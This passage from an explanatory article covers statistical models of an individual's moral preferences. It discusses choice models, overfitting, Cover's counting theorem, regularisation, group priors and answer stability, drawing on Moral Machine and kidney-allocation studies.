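# Learning One Person's Moral Preferences from Few Judgements: Overfitting and the Group Prior

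## How one person's moral judgements are turned into a model

A model of a person's moral preferences is a formula that takes a description of a moral choice and gives the probability that the person would choose each option. To build it, researchers ask the person about hypothetical dilemmas, record the answers, and look for the formula that best fits them. Psychologists use such models to study moral judgement. Some computer scientists also want to use them to guide machines whose decisions affect people's lives, such as driverless cars or the software that matches donor kidneys to patients. But most people answer only a dozen or so dilemmas, which is little data for building a model.

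The largest collection of such answers comes from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide what a driverless car with failed brakes should do. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million decisions from it. Each scenario on the site is a single dilemma with two possible outcomes. In one scenario, the car can stay on course and kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing on a red signal, or swerve and kill its three passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. The visitor clicks on the outcome they prefer, and the next scenario appears.

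### From a scenario to a probability

To make a person's clicks usable in a formula, *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) describes each outcome by who survives it, using a list of 24 entries. The entries cover the site's twenty character types and factors such as the traffic light. If swerving saves two elderly men, one elderly woman and three people crossing on red, those entries are 2, 1 and 3, and every other entry is 0.

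They then describe the characters by their shared traits. An elderly man counts once under "male" and once under "old", so the outcome of swerving now scores 3 for "old". This leaves 18 features, where a feature is any measured property of an outcome. The regrouping shortens the list and lets an answer about elderly men also inform predictions about elderly women.

Each person has a weight for each feature, which is a number for how strongly that feature moves their choice and in which direction. To predict a choice, subtract the features of one outcome from those of the other, multiply each difference by the person's weight, and add up the results:

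U = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ

Here d₁ is the amount of the first feature that swerving saves minus the amount that staying saves, w₁ is the person's weight for it, and so on through the list. The logistic function, an S-shaped curve, then turns the sum into a probability:

P(swerve) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U))

When U is zero, the two outcomes are equally attractive and the probability is 50%. A large positive U pushes the probability towards 100%, and a large negative U pushes it towards zero. A formula that turns weighted features into the probability of each choice is called a choice model.

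Take the scenario above with only three features and an imaginary visitor, Anna, whose weights are invented for the purpose.

| Feature | Saved by swerving | Saved by staying | Difference | Anna's weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elderly people | 3 | 0 | +3 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| Children | 0 | 1 | −1 | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| People crossing on red | 3 | 0 | +3 | −0.3 | −0.9 |

The products add up to −2.3, and the logistic function turns that into a probability of about 9%. Anna would probably let the car stay on course and kill the pedestrians. (Her negative weight for elderly people does not mean that she would rather they died. A fuller model would also have a weight for the number of lives saved, but the outcomes tie at three lives each, so leaving it out changes nothing here.)

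Ben faces the same scenario, but his weights are +0.1 for elderly people, +0.5 for children, and zero for the traffic light. His sum is −0.2, which gives a 45% probability of swerving. Ben and Anna differ only in their weights, so in this approach a model of a person is a list of weights.

The size of the weights matters as well as their proportions. If all of Anna's weights were twice as large, she would favour the same outcome, but her probability of swerving would drop from 9% to 1%. Larger weights describe someone who answers more consistently. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) put the same dilemmas to the same people over two weeks, and some of the answers changed. This is a good reason to predict probabilities rather than certainties.

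Researchers can't observe Anna's weights directly, so they estimate them from her answers by searching for the weights that make those answers as probable as possible. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) did this separately for each of 1,303,778 Moral Machine visitors, using 23 features and a curve based on the normal distribution instead of the logistic one. Because the curve is applied to a weighted sum, the quantity to maximise has no false peaks where the search could get stuck. This made it practical to run the search more than a million times.

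The method is old but still in use. When applied to choices between pairs, its logistic version is called the Bradley-Terry model, after a 1952 paper. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses a closely related model to estimate the preferences of 2,387 people one by one, though from choices between texts rather than moral dilemmas. Unlike earlier versions, it gets its features by having a language model encode each text as numbers, which it then reduces to 15 features that a human can interpret.

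### What a neural network does instead

A weighted sum is a strong assumption, because it means that three children count exactly three times as much as one, and that crossing on red counts against a pregnant woman exactly as much as against a criminal. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, found cases where this assumption leads to very inaccurate predictions. In one, the car is heading for a pregnant woman crossing illegally and can swerve into a cat crossing legally. About 78% of visitors saved the woman, but a choice model fitted to millions of pooled answers predicted 41%.

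The reason lies in the fitted weights, which included a heavy penalty for crossing illegally and another for making the car swerve. Together, these penalties outweighed the difference in value between a woman and a cat. Visitors seem to have followed something more like a rule that humans come before animals, regardless of the traffic signal. A weighted sum can include such a rule, but only if a researcher thinks of it and adds a feature for it.

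In principle, a neural network can work without such help. It consists of layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, replaces the result with zero if it is negative, and passes it to the next layer. The last layer produces the probability. Because sums feed into further sums with a cut-off in between, the effect of a red light can depend on who is crossing. Agrawal and colleagues used three layers of 32 units each, with 42 inputs that completely described the scenario. The network predicted 80% for the woman and the cat.

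The drawback is that the network has many more adjustable numbers. In a second paper, *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019), Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths report over three thousand for the network and 22 for the choice model (one for each character type, one for having to swerve and one for crossing illegally). Some of the extra numbers are used to learn from the data what is built into the choice model, such as that a girl on the left of the road is worth the same as a girl on the right.

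The neural network needed a lot of data to outperform the choice models. With about 12.5 million decisions, it predicted 77.4% of new answers correctly, compared with 76.3% for the best of the initial choice models, a small gain for three thousand extra parameters. Agrawal and colleagues closed most of that gap by adding six features to the choice model by hand, including one for choices between humans and animals, which raised its accuracy to 77.1%. With fewer than about 100,000 decisions, the network had no advantage, and on small datasets it did worse. One hundred thousand decisions is more than seven thousand times what one visitor supplies in a session, so training such a network from scratch on one person's answers looks hopeless.

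These results are from 2019, and researchers no longer have to train a model from scratch. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) took large language models, already trained on enormous amounts of text, and trained them a little further on a small set of human decisions about kidney patients. This often brought the models' choices substantially closer to those of the population, though the experiment did not match them to any one person's.

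### Training, testing and the group

Researchers usually test weights like Anna's on answers that were not used to fit them. Testing them on the same answers would show little, because the search chose the weights to suit those answers. The answers used to fit the model are called training answers, and those kept back only for testing are called held-out answers. Kim and colleagues took each respondent's first 13 answers, trained on the first eight and tested on the other five.

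A model that does well on the training answers and poorly on the held-out ones has probably overfitted, which means it has fitted accidents in the training answers as well as the systematic patterns. Suppose that Anna clicks on the wrong side once in her first eight scenarios. A formula with enough adjustable numbers can reproduce that slip along with the seven answers she meant, and this will make its predictions for new scenarios worse. Accidents may also come from the scenarios themselves, for example if the only doctor she was shown happened to stand next to two children.

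One way around the shortage of answers is to use a group model, which is fitted to many people's answers and makes the same prediction for everyone. The networks and choice models of Agrawal and colleagues are all group models. Freedman and colleagues also used one in an early kidney study, where they pooled all their respondents' answers to estimate a single set of scores for types of patient. According to *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020), pooling would be fine if people largely agreed, but the preferences in that survey varied greatly.

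An individual model, by contrast, makes predictions that depend on the person's own answers, though it can also use other people's. If nine people in ten save the child in some scenario, it is sensible to expect Anna to do so before she has answered anything, and to revise that expectation as her answers come in. A prior is an expectation held before seeing the data, and a group prior is one based on other people's answers. The 2018 model of Kim and colleagues includes a group prior, and it predicted held-out answers better than a version that treated each respondent as unrelated to the rest.

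This makes a good score harder to interpret. If Anna is a fairly typical person, a group model will predict most of her answers without any information specific to her. An individual model that relies heavily on the group will score well for the same reason.

### Where the answers come from

Two kinds of dilemma supply most of the evidence on moral choices discussed here, and they are short of different things.

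The Moral Machine collects very few answers from each of an enormous number of people. A session consists of 13 scenarios. According to the supplementary material by Awad and colleagues, two scenarios set humans against pets, two set the young against the old, and two each test gender, physical fitness, social standing and the number of lives. The thirteenth is completely random. The site also varies whether the car has to swerve to save a group, whether the potential victims are passengers or pedestrians, and what the crossing signals show. There are about 26 million possible dilemmas even without the random scenarios, and a visitor who finishes one session sees only 13 scenarios.

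Visitors to the Moral Machine site can leave early or start again, and those in the data used by Noothigattu and colleagues gave about 14 answers each on average. The researchers conceded that this may be too few for a truly accurate model of a voter. A minority of visitors answered far more, and *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* analyses only people with between 100 and 500 responses. This makes the individual estimates much more reliable, but people who complete eight or more sessions are probably not typical visitors.

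Kidney-allocation studies tend to have the opposite problem. Participants choose which of two patients, each described by a few features, should get the one available kidney. The first study by Boerstler and colleagues used four features: the decades of life the patient stood to gain, the number of dependent children, the number of drinks a day before diagnosis, and the number of serious crimes committed. The formula is the same as before, but with the difference between patients A and B in place of the difference between swerving and staying. Each feature had three possible values, so there were only 6,561 ways to pair two patients, and participants answered 60 scenarios a session for up to ten sessions. The analysis kept those who gave at least 300 answers, which left 19 people in this study and 52 in a second one with five features.

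Some kidney studies collect less data. The main comparison by Dickerson and colleagues uses 14 scenarios from earlier research, the same for every respondent, with patients who differ in age, drinking and dependents. Nine scenarios vary one feature at a time, and the other five pit features against each other. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) uses only three comparisons per participant and an interview about the reasoning behind them.

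In both kinds of study the researchers choose the features, and their choice is open to dispute. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) notes that people disagree about whether a criminal record or the number of dependents should count at all in allocating kidneys. Noothigattu and colleagues had similar doubts about gender and profession in the Moral Machine, and pointed out that its scenarios leave out probabilities and degrees of harm. If Anna cares about something that isn't among the features, the model can't give it a weight, however many questions she answers.

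Even if the features are the right ones, Anna's own answers may not be enough to determine her weights. Other people's answers may then help, but it is not obvious how much they can add or when they will mislead. Someone also has to test whether the finished model describes Anna or only people in general.

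## Why a few judgements may not determine a model

Fitting a choice model to Anna's answers is like solving equations with her 18 weights as the unknowns. Each answer gives one clue about the weights, so eight answers are too few to determine them. Counting weights and answers shows how much is left open, but it is a poorer guide to how well a model will predict. Some models with far more parameters than answers predict surprisingly well.

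### What eight answers leave open

In the earlier scenario with three elderly people crossing on red, Anna's weights (−0.2 for elderly people, +0.8 for children and −0.3 for crossing on red) gave a sum of −2.3 and a 9% probability of swerving. If her weight for elderly people were +2 and her weight for crossing on red were −2.5, the sum and the probability would be the same. Anna would then strongly favour elderly people instead of slightly disfavouring them, but she would also object much more strongly to crossing on red. No answer to this scenario could help a researcher choose between the two sets of weights, because every elderly person in it is also crossing on red.

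They would differ in another scenario, where swerving saves three elderly people and staying saves three younger adults, at a crossing without a signal. The original Anna would swerve with a probability of 35%, and her double with a probability of more than 99%.

The model represents a scenario only as a list of differences between its outcomes, here +3, −1 and +3. It predicts from the weighted sum of these differences, so changing the weights without changing the sum leaves the prediction the same. Each new answer removes at most one direction in which the weights can vary, and it removes none if its list is a linear combination of earlier ones.

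With the 18 features of Kim and colleagues and eight training answers, there are at least 10 independent directions in which Anna's weights can change by any amount without altering the probability of any training answer. Most of these directions combine changes to several weights, such as more sympathy for elderly people and less for jaywalkers, so nearly all 18 weights may be uncertain, rather than just ten.

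At least ten directions are left open, and more are if the scenarios resemble each other. For instance, a Moral Machine session contains only two scenarios about physical fitness. If the order is random, there is a 13% chance that both are among the last five, which Kim and colleagues kept for testing. Noothigattu and colleagues had about 14 answers per visitor and 23 weights to estimate, which leaves at least nine directions open for the average visitor.

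The model still needs all 18 weights to make a prediction, so something other than the judgements has to set their values along the open directions. A common solution is to penalise large weights, which is a form of regularisation. The search then maximises the fit minus a multiple of the sum of the squared weights. Moving along an open direction can't improve the fit, so the penalty alone determines the weights' values along that direction.

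In the example with the three elderly jaywalkers, the smallest weights that add up to −2.3 are −0.36 for elderly people, +0.12 for children and −0.36 for crossing on red. Age and lawbreaking get equal weight because of the penalty, and nothing Anna did supports that equal split. A group prior would replace it with a different assumption.

### Why a perfect fit shows nothing

With eight answers and 18 features, a good fit to the training answers doesn't show that the weights are even roughly right. Suppose the eight lists of differences are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. A researcher can then choose any eight values for the sums U and find weights that produce them exactly, because this only requires solving eight independent equations with 18 unknowns. If the researcher chooses a positive value wherever Anna swerved and a negative one wherever she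 stayed, the resulting model reproduces all eight answers.

The same method works for all 2⁸ = 256 possible patterns of eight two-way choices, including any produced by tossing a coin each time. The model would therefore reach 100% training accuracy whatever Anna chose, so we can't learn anything about her from that accuracy.

In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover published a count that shows when this changes. If a person answers N scenarios described by d features, a weighted sum can reproduce this many of the 2ᴺ possible patterns of answers:

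C(N, d) = 2 × [ (N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d−1) ]

Here (n choose k) is the number of ways to pick k things out of n. The proof adds one scenario at a time. If some weights reproduce a pattern of answers to the existing scenarios, they also predict an answer to the new one, so the pattern can be extended in at least one way. Both extensions are possible exactly when some weights reproduce the old pattern and give the new scenario a U of zero, because a small change to those weights can then make U positive or negative. Requiring U to be zero reduces the dimension by one, so there are C(N, d−1) patterns of this kind. Therefore C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d−1), and the formula solves this equation.

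The share of patterns that a weighted sum can reproduce equals the probability of getting fewer than d heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin. For 36 answers and 18 features, this is the probability of fewer than 18 heads in 35 tosses, which is exactly one half.

| Answers | Possible patterns | Reproducible with 18 features | Reproducible with 3 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 100% | 23% |
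| 20 | about 1 million | 99.996% | 0.04% |
| 30 | about 1 billion | 87% | under 0.0001% |
| 36 | about 69 billion | 50% | under 0.0001% |
| 50 | about 1 quadrillion | 2% | under 0.0001% |

If someone answered 30 Moral Machine scenarios at random, a model with 18 weights would have an 87% chance of fitting every answer, which would make the person look perfectly principled. With only three features, a perfect fit to 20 answers would be strong evidence that the person was weighing those features.

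Cover's count assumes that the scenarios are in general position, which for 18 features means that every set of up to 18 lists of differences is linearly independent. Real scenarios can easily violate this, because their features are small whole numbers and many of the differences are zero. The percentages are then upper limits. They also treat all patterns of judgements as equally likely, as if each judgement were a coin toss. A person who weighs the features, with an occasional slip, will produce a perfectly fitting pattern more often than coin tosses would.

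A perfect fit also means that maximum likelihood, the method of choosing the weights that make the answers most probable, has no finite solution. Suppose that some set of weights favours all eight of Anna's answers, giving each a probability of 80%. The probability of all eight together is 0.8⁸, or 17%. Doubling every weight raises it to 62%, and tripling them raises it to 88%. However large the weights are, scaling them all up by the same factor raises the probability further, and it approaches 100% but never reaches it.

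Noothigattu and colleagues found that the quantity to maximise has no false peaks, but with Anna's judgements it has no highest point at all. A computer will still return some weights. Their size depends on when the software stops, or on a limit or penalty that the researcher has set. Taken at face value, very large weights imply that Anna never hesitates and would never contradict herself, and eight judgements are weak evidence for that.

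Wiedeman, Wang and Kruger (2020), in *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning*, tested maximum likelihood on simulated visitors whose true weights they knew. They based the population roughly on the weights that Kim and colleagues had inferred for Danish visitors, and used the same 18 features. Maximum likelihood estimated each visitor's weights from only eight answers to random scenarios. A model that also used the mean and spread of the population's weights predicted new answers better in every comparison, even when the distribution of the simulated weights was far from the bell curve that the model assumed.

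Random scenarios with 18 features nearly always give eight linearly independent lists, so the maximum-likelihood weights in this simulation must have depended partly on where the search stopped. The comparison also favoured the model with the group information, because Wiedeman and colleagues gave it the exact mean and spread, which a researcher with real visitors would have to estimate.

### What changes with a network

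A few judgements constrain a neural network even less. We can see this with data from *Indecision Modeling*, in which McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked 132 people to choose between two kidney patients in 40 scenarios each. The patients had random values for three features: age, alcohol consumption and number of young dependents. The researchers then fitted several models to each person separately, training on a random half of the answers and testing on the other half.

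One of the models was a network with two layers of 32 and 16 units. It has roughly 700 adjustable numbers (673 if the inputs are the three differences between the patients, 769 if they are three values for each patient), all set from 20 answers.

A weighted sum of three features can reproduce at most 382 of the 1,048,576 possible patterns of 20 answers, while the network can reproduce all of them as long as no two scenarios are identical. This is because some weighted sum of the features gives every scenario a different score. Each of the 32 units in the network's first layer can put one bend in the network's output at any chosen score, and 20 bends are enough to make the output go up or down as each answer requires.

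McElfresh and colleagues measured fit by log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the answer the person chose. A perfect prediction scores zero, and random guessing between two patients scores −0.69. A separate group of respondents could also choose to flip a coin, and random guessing among their three options scores −1.10. The scores below are medians over the respondents.

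| Model fitted to one person | Two options: training | Two options: new answers | With coin flip: training | With coin flip: new answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | −0.03 | −0.49 | −0.04 | −1.15 |
| Logistic choice model | −0.53 | −0.55 | −0.84 | −0.90 |
| Choice model with an indecision threshold | −0.44 | −0.47 | −0.82 | −0.85 |
| Guessing | −0.69 | −0.69 | −1.10 | −1.10 |

When people had to pick a patient, the network typically gave its training answers a probability of about 97% and new answers about 61%, so its training score greatly overstated how well it predicted new answers. It still did slightly better on new answers than the logistic choice model, which scored 58% on them and nearly the same on its training answers. An overfitted model can still predict new answers better than a model that is too rigid to fit the person well.

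The choice model with a threshold adds the assumption that people are undecided when two patients seem about equally deserving. It needs only a few parameters and did better than the network in both groups. The network did worse than guessing when a coin flip was an option.

Performance also varied widely between people, which the medians don't show. Of the 132 respondents who had to pick a patient, the network was the best of eight models for 61, but second or third best for only ten. McElfresh and colleagues suspected that it overfitted in the cases where it did badly.

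### Why counting parameters isn't enough

A network with about 700 parameters did not fail for everyone, so the number of parameters can't be all that matters. Earlier work on the Moral Machine data may partly explain why. In the 2019 comparison by Agrawal and colleagues, the choice models already predicted well on samples the size of a large laboratory experiment, while the network needed about 100,000 pooled decisions to overtake them.

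The choice models also differed in size, and the benefit of extra parameters depended on what they stood for:

| Model of the pooled answers | Accuracy on new answers |
|---|---|
| One weight shared by all characters | 57.1% |
| One weight for humans, one for animals | 63.0% |
| A weight for each of the 20 characters | 73.2% |
| The same, plus weights for swerving and for crossing illegally | 76.3% |
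| Neural network | 77.4% |

Adding two well-chosen weights to the 20-weight model raised its accuracy by about three points, nearly three times the further gain from using the network.

The second paper by Agrawal and colleagues repeated the comparison on 15.2 million decisions and made the test stricter by using only dilemmas that never appeared in training. The curves had the same shape, and the choice models were nearly as good on small samples as on large ones.

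They then gave the network the six features that had improved the choice model, which mark the theme of a dilemma, such as humans against animals. The larger network did better than the original on small samples and about equally well on large ones. Its parameter count alone would suggest worse results on small samples, since the extra inputs add parameters. But the themes were relevant to people's choices, and the original network had to learn them from raw lists of characters, where identifying a single theme means combining some twenty inputs. With enough data it learned them, and the extra inputs became redundant.

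A flexible model also doesn't have to reproduce every anomaly in its data. One dilemma in the second paper was a choice between killing four humans and killing a dog and three cats, and 99.4% of the 649 visitors who saw it chose to kill the humans. In 44 very similar dilemmas, between 11% and 26% did. The 99.4% is probably an error or a fluke. A table of past answers would repeat it, but the network predicted 17% because the many similar dilemmas lowered its estimate.

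Eight answers from one person don't include many similar cases, so something else has to protect against overfitting. Regularisation can help by penalising large weights in the network, which favours patterns that change smoothly from one scenario to the next.

### Twenty answers that were enough

The best evidence that a network can learn from one person alone, despite the figure of 100,000 decisions, is a more recent experiment by Dickerson and colleagues. They went back to the 132 kidney respondents who had to pick a patient, fitted a network to 20 of each person's answers, and tested it on the other 20. Each network again had two layers of 32 and 16 units and was trained on nobody else's answers.

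The network predicted 82.44% of the new answers correctly. A decision tree, which predicts through a chain of up to four yes-or-no questions, got 76.56% right. With 2,640 test answers, a gap of about six points is unlikely to be luck. On the version with a coin-flip option, the network got 76.09% right and the tree 71.12%.

Here the network did better than the tree, although it has about 700 adjustable parameters and the tree has at most 15 questions. One plausible reason is that a tree divides the scenarios into separate groups, whereas people seem to trade the features off gradually, so that a small difference in age can offset a small difference in drinking.

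Eight large language models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, used the same information much less effectively. They received a respondent's 20 answers as text and had to predict that respondent's remaining answers. Their accuracy ranged from 54% to 64% without the 20 answers and from 51% to 64% with them. Four models improved and four got worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained the most, rising from 58.5% to 64.2%, and DeepSeek-V3 lost the most, falling from 59.9% to 54.4%.

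All eight models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may do better. But the comparison shows that the 20 answers contained usable information that these models failed to extract from a prompt, so the method of learning limited their performance, rather than the number of answers.

The design made the network's task easier because it described each patient by only three features and collected nearly seven answers per feature from each person. A Moral Machine visitor who gives eight answers has provided less than half an answer for each of the 18 features, and would need to give 120 answers, over more than nine sessions, to reach the same ratio.

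The regularisation was also strong. The training minimised the prediction error plus a penalty:

average error + (0.1 / (2 × 20)) × (sum of the squared weights)

The researchers chose the value 0.1, which is a thousand times their software's default, and 20 is the number of training answers. With this penalty, training favours a large weight only if it clearly improves the fit. The penalty also keeps the best weights finite, even when the network could reproduce all 20 answers.

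The good accuracy can be consistent with the poor log-likelihoods that McElfresh and colleagues found for a network of the same size. Different regularisation could explain some of the difference, but the two measures also treat wrong predictions differently. A wrong prediction lowers accuracy by the same amount whether the network gave the wrong patient 51% or 99%, while the log-likelihood of the person's answer is −0.7 in the first case and −4.6 in the second. An overconfident network can therefore pick the right patient most of the time and still have a worse log-likelihood than guessing.

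It is unclear how much of the 82.44% comes from learning the individual's own preferences, because Dickerson and colleagues didn't test a group model on the same held-out answers. In another experiment, they apparently pooled the first 30 answers of all 132 respondents for training and tested on everyone's last ten. The network then scored 76.58% and the tree 77.56%. The networks trained on individuals scored about six points higher than the pooled network, and the individual trees about one point lower than the pooled tree. But the training sets and test answers differ, so neither difference is a reliable estimate of the gain from personal data.

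There are two reasons to expect a group model to do well on these scenarios. First, McElfresh and colleagues found that most respondents' weights favoured patients who were younger, drank less and had more dependents. Second, when the features are random, one patient will match or beat the other on all three in at least a quarter of the scenarios, and a model can get most of those right without any data on Anna.

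### When n answers are few

The number of features in the model is only a rough guide to how many answers it needs. That depends more on how many of the features matter to the person, and whether the researcher knows which ones. If Anna cared about only three of the 18 and the researcher knew which three, eight answers might be enough to estimate roughly how much each matters to her. If the researcher didn't know, eight answers couldn't reliably identify the three, even if Anna never made a mistake, because there are 816 ways to choose three features from 18 and eight two-way answers can form only 256 patterns. The scenarios also have to vary the features separately. If every elderly person in them crosses on red, even a thousand dilemmas won't distinguish Anna from her double.

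Noise raises the number of answers needed, and what counts as noise depends on the model. McElfresh and colleagues also trained their network on pooled answers. With 400 answers from 20 people, its average log-likelihood on new answers from the same people was −0.85, worse than a coin toss. With 2,000 answers from 100 people, it was −0.51, on a test that included people who were not in the training data. The networks for single respondents had a median of −0.49 after only 20 answers each. The comparison is rough, because a few confident mistakes can lower an average but not a median, but disagreement between people probably explains part of the gap. If Anna and Ben answer similar scenarios differently, a group model has to treat the difference as noise, though each of them may be perfectly consistent. One person's answers are also noisy, since people sometimes contradict themselves.

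A more flexible model can fit more of that noise. A weighted sum of three features can fit little of the noise in 20 answers, while an unpenalised network can fit all of it. The strength of the penalty matters as much as the number of units, and a researcher has to choose it without using the test answers. With only 20 answers from one person, the researcher must either hold some out to compare settings or use a setting that worked for other people.

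## How much a single answer reveals

Anna's choice between swerving and staying gives a researcher at most one bit of information, the amount in a yes-or-no answer when both answers were equally likely beforehand. Her choice usually gives less, because the researcher could partly have predicted it and Anna might have answered differently on another day.

### Less than one bit

If a researcher expects Anna to swerve with probability q, her answer carries this many bits on average:

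H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂ (1 − q)

This quantity, the entropy, is 1 bit when q is 50% and 0.47 bits when q is 90%. In one of the kidney scenarios that Boerstler and colleagues used, 99.2% of the answers favoured the same patient, so one more answer to that scenario gives on average less than a tenth of a bit of information.

Inconsistency further reduces what an answer reveals. Suppose Anna favours one of the two outcomes and picks it with probability p each time she sees the scenario, and the researcher has no idea which one she favours. Her answer then carries one bit of information, but H(p) of that is about whether she picked the outcome she favours on that occasion. The remaining 1 − H(p) is about her preference. If p is 92%, that is about 0.6 bits.

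Eight such answers provide less than five bits of information. Finding which three of 18 features matter to a person takes 9.7 bits, the base-2 logarithm of the 816 possibilities. Someone who never made a mistake would need to give at least ten answers to provide that much, and Anna would need to give about 17.

### From repeated answers to an accuracy ceiling

Researchers can't observe p, but they can show Anna the same scenario twice. Her answers match if she picks the favoured outcome both times, which has probability p², or the other outcome both times, which has probability (1 − p)². The expected agreement between the two answers is therefore

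a = p² + (1 − p)²

and solving for p gives

p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

No model can predict Anna's slips, so the most accurate strategy is to predict the outcome she favours every time. That prediction is right with probability p, so p is the accuracy ceiling. The ceiling is higher than the agreement because agreement depends on two answers, either of which could be a slip, while accuracy depends on only one.

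| Agreement between two answers | Accuracy ceiling (p) | Most that one answer reveals |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1 bit |
| 95% | 97% | 0.83 bit |
| 90% | 95% | 0.70 bit |
| 85% | 92% | 0.59 bit |
| 80% | 89% | 0.49 bit |
| 75% | 85% | 0.40 bit |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |

The formula assumes the two answers are independent. If Anna remembers her first answer and repeats it to be consistent, agreement rises and the formula overestimates the ceiling.

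The formula also assumes the same p for every scenario and every person. If Anna is certain about half the scenarios and tosses a coin for the rest, she will repeat her answers 75% of the time. The formula converts this into a ceiling of 85%, but no model could predict more than 75% of her answers. The estimate is always too high when it averages over people or scenarios that differ in p.

A change of view makes the estimated ceiling too low. If Anna changes her mind between Monday and Tuesday but is perfectly consistent within each day, her answers on the two days agree poorly, yet a model could predict either day's answers without error. Some slips may also be predictable. If Anna tends to pick the patient on the left when she is torn, a model that includes the screen layout can exceed the ceiling.

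### How often people change their answers

To measure consistency, Boerstler and colleagues hid six repeated scenarios among the 60 in each session, three meant to be easy and three meant to be controversial. Each appeared once per session in the first study and twice per session in the second, with the patients' positions and the order of the features shuffled to make it harder to recognise. The analysis covers 19 of the 30 people recruited for the first study and 52 of the 82 recruited for the second.

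Their measure of stability is the share of a person's answers that went to the patient they chose more often. This estimates p directly, so it needs no conversion. The estimate tends to be slightly too high, because the more frequent answer counts as the favoured one even if it led only by chance. Someone who tossed a coin at all 20 presentations would score about 59% on average.

On the easy scenarios, stability was about 99% in both studies. On the controversial ones, it was 90–95% in the first study and 86–88% in the second. Stability varied widely between people. In one controversial scenario, 20 people never changed their answer, while four had stability below 60%. Only five of the 52 people in the second study were perfectly stable on all six scenarios.

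Because of these differences, the conversion formula can overestimate the ceiling. In that scenario, the average stability was 85.8%, with a standard deviation of 14.1 percentage points between people, so we can expect two answers by the same person to match about 80% of the time. From that 80% alone, the formula would give a ceiling of 89%, about three points too high.

Boerstler and colleagues estimated each person's weights and computed the gap between the two patients' total scores. In the controversial scenarios, people with a smaller gap changed their answers more often (the correlation between gap and stability was 0.43). The logistic choice model predicts this, because its probabilities approach 50% as U approaches zero. The number of features on which the patients differed didn't explain which scenarios were unstable, since one easy scenario had as many differences as the controversial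 ones.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) report a larger study of the same type. They recruited 1,410 people for five sessions of 60 scenarios each and described each patient by eight features. Their analysis covers the 404 people who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks, of whom only 132 completed all five. Six scenarios appeared twice in every session.

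On average, people departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the scenario. They were most consistent when seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and less consistent when the features were evenly split. People whose answers drew on more features were also less consistent.

Both studies are about kidneys, and Boerstler and colleagues warn that dilemmas about driverless cars might give very different results. They cite an earlier study by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong that used dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others, which are more like those in the Moral Machine. In that study, between 8% and 20% of participants reversed their answer when asked again. Agreement was therefore between 80% and 92%, for which the formula gives ceilings between 89% and 96%.

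### Noise or a change of view

A changed answer may be a slip or a new opinion, and the answer alone doesn't show which. Boerstler and colleagues tried to distinguish the two by fitting a separate model to each session and comparing the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, models of the same person from different sessions made the same prediction for 80% of the pairs on average.

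Some of the disagreement arises because 60 answers don't determine a model completely. To see how much, Boerstler and colleagues simulated people who followed a fixed list of rules without exception. The session models of these simulated people agreed on 89% of the pairs. The researchers took the difference between simulated and real people as evidence that real people change how they decide. But the simulated people never made mistakes, and mistakes alone would also make the session models differ.

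Models of two different people agreed on 73% of the pairs, about six points less than models trained on two separate sessions from the same person. The true gap is probably larger, because the models of different people were trained on all of each person's sessions, which made them more reliable than the same-person models, which were trained on one session each.

The larger study offers better evidence of real change, because Keswani and colleagues also looked at the time between sessions. Agreement between the models from two sessions fell as the interval grew, though the correlation was only −0.12. If slips were the only cause of disagreement, the models should disagree as much after a day as after a week.

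They also divided the participants into four groups, using median splits on how stable their answers were and how well their session models agreed.

| Answers | Session models | People | Development over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied more and more on their most important feature |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | The same, but started out using more features |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Little change, and continued to use many features |
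| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Weights differed considerably between sessions |

The 55 people with unstable answers but stable models seem to have settled views that they report with some noise. The 153 whose answers and models were both unstable are harder to classify. Keswani and colleagues report that this group's model weights moved further and further over the sessions. But their measure adds up squared changes, so it can only rise, and slips in answering would also make it rise.

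In a second, more informative test, the researchers trained a network on each person's answers from one session and tested it on that person's later sessions. The network made more errors as the number of questions since training grew, and this trend was clear for three of the four training sessions. A gradual change in people's views would explain this, but they may also have answered more carelessly as the study went on.

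The more stable people came to rely on fewer features, but even that could be because they got tired or because they were working out what matters to them. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't distinguish causes like these, which is one argument for also asking people for their reasons.

Instability makes people harder to predict, whatever its cause. Networks trained on 80% of each person's answers and tested on the rest had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 least stable people than for the 147 most stable.

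### One slip among eight answers

If p is 92%, there is a 49% chance that at least one of Anna's eight training answers is a slip. The damage depends on how many of the other answers bear on the same feature.

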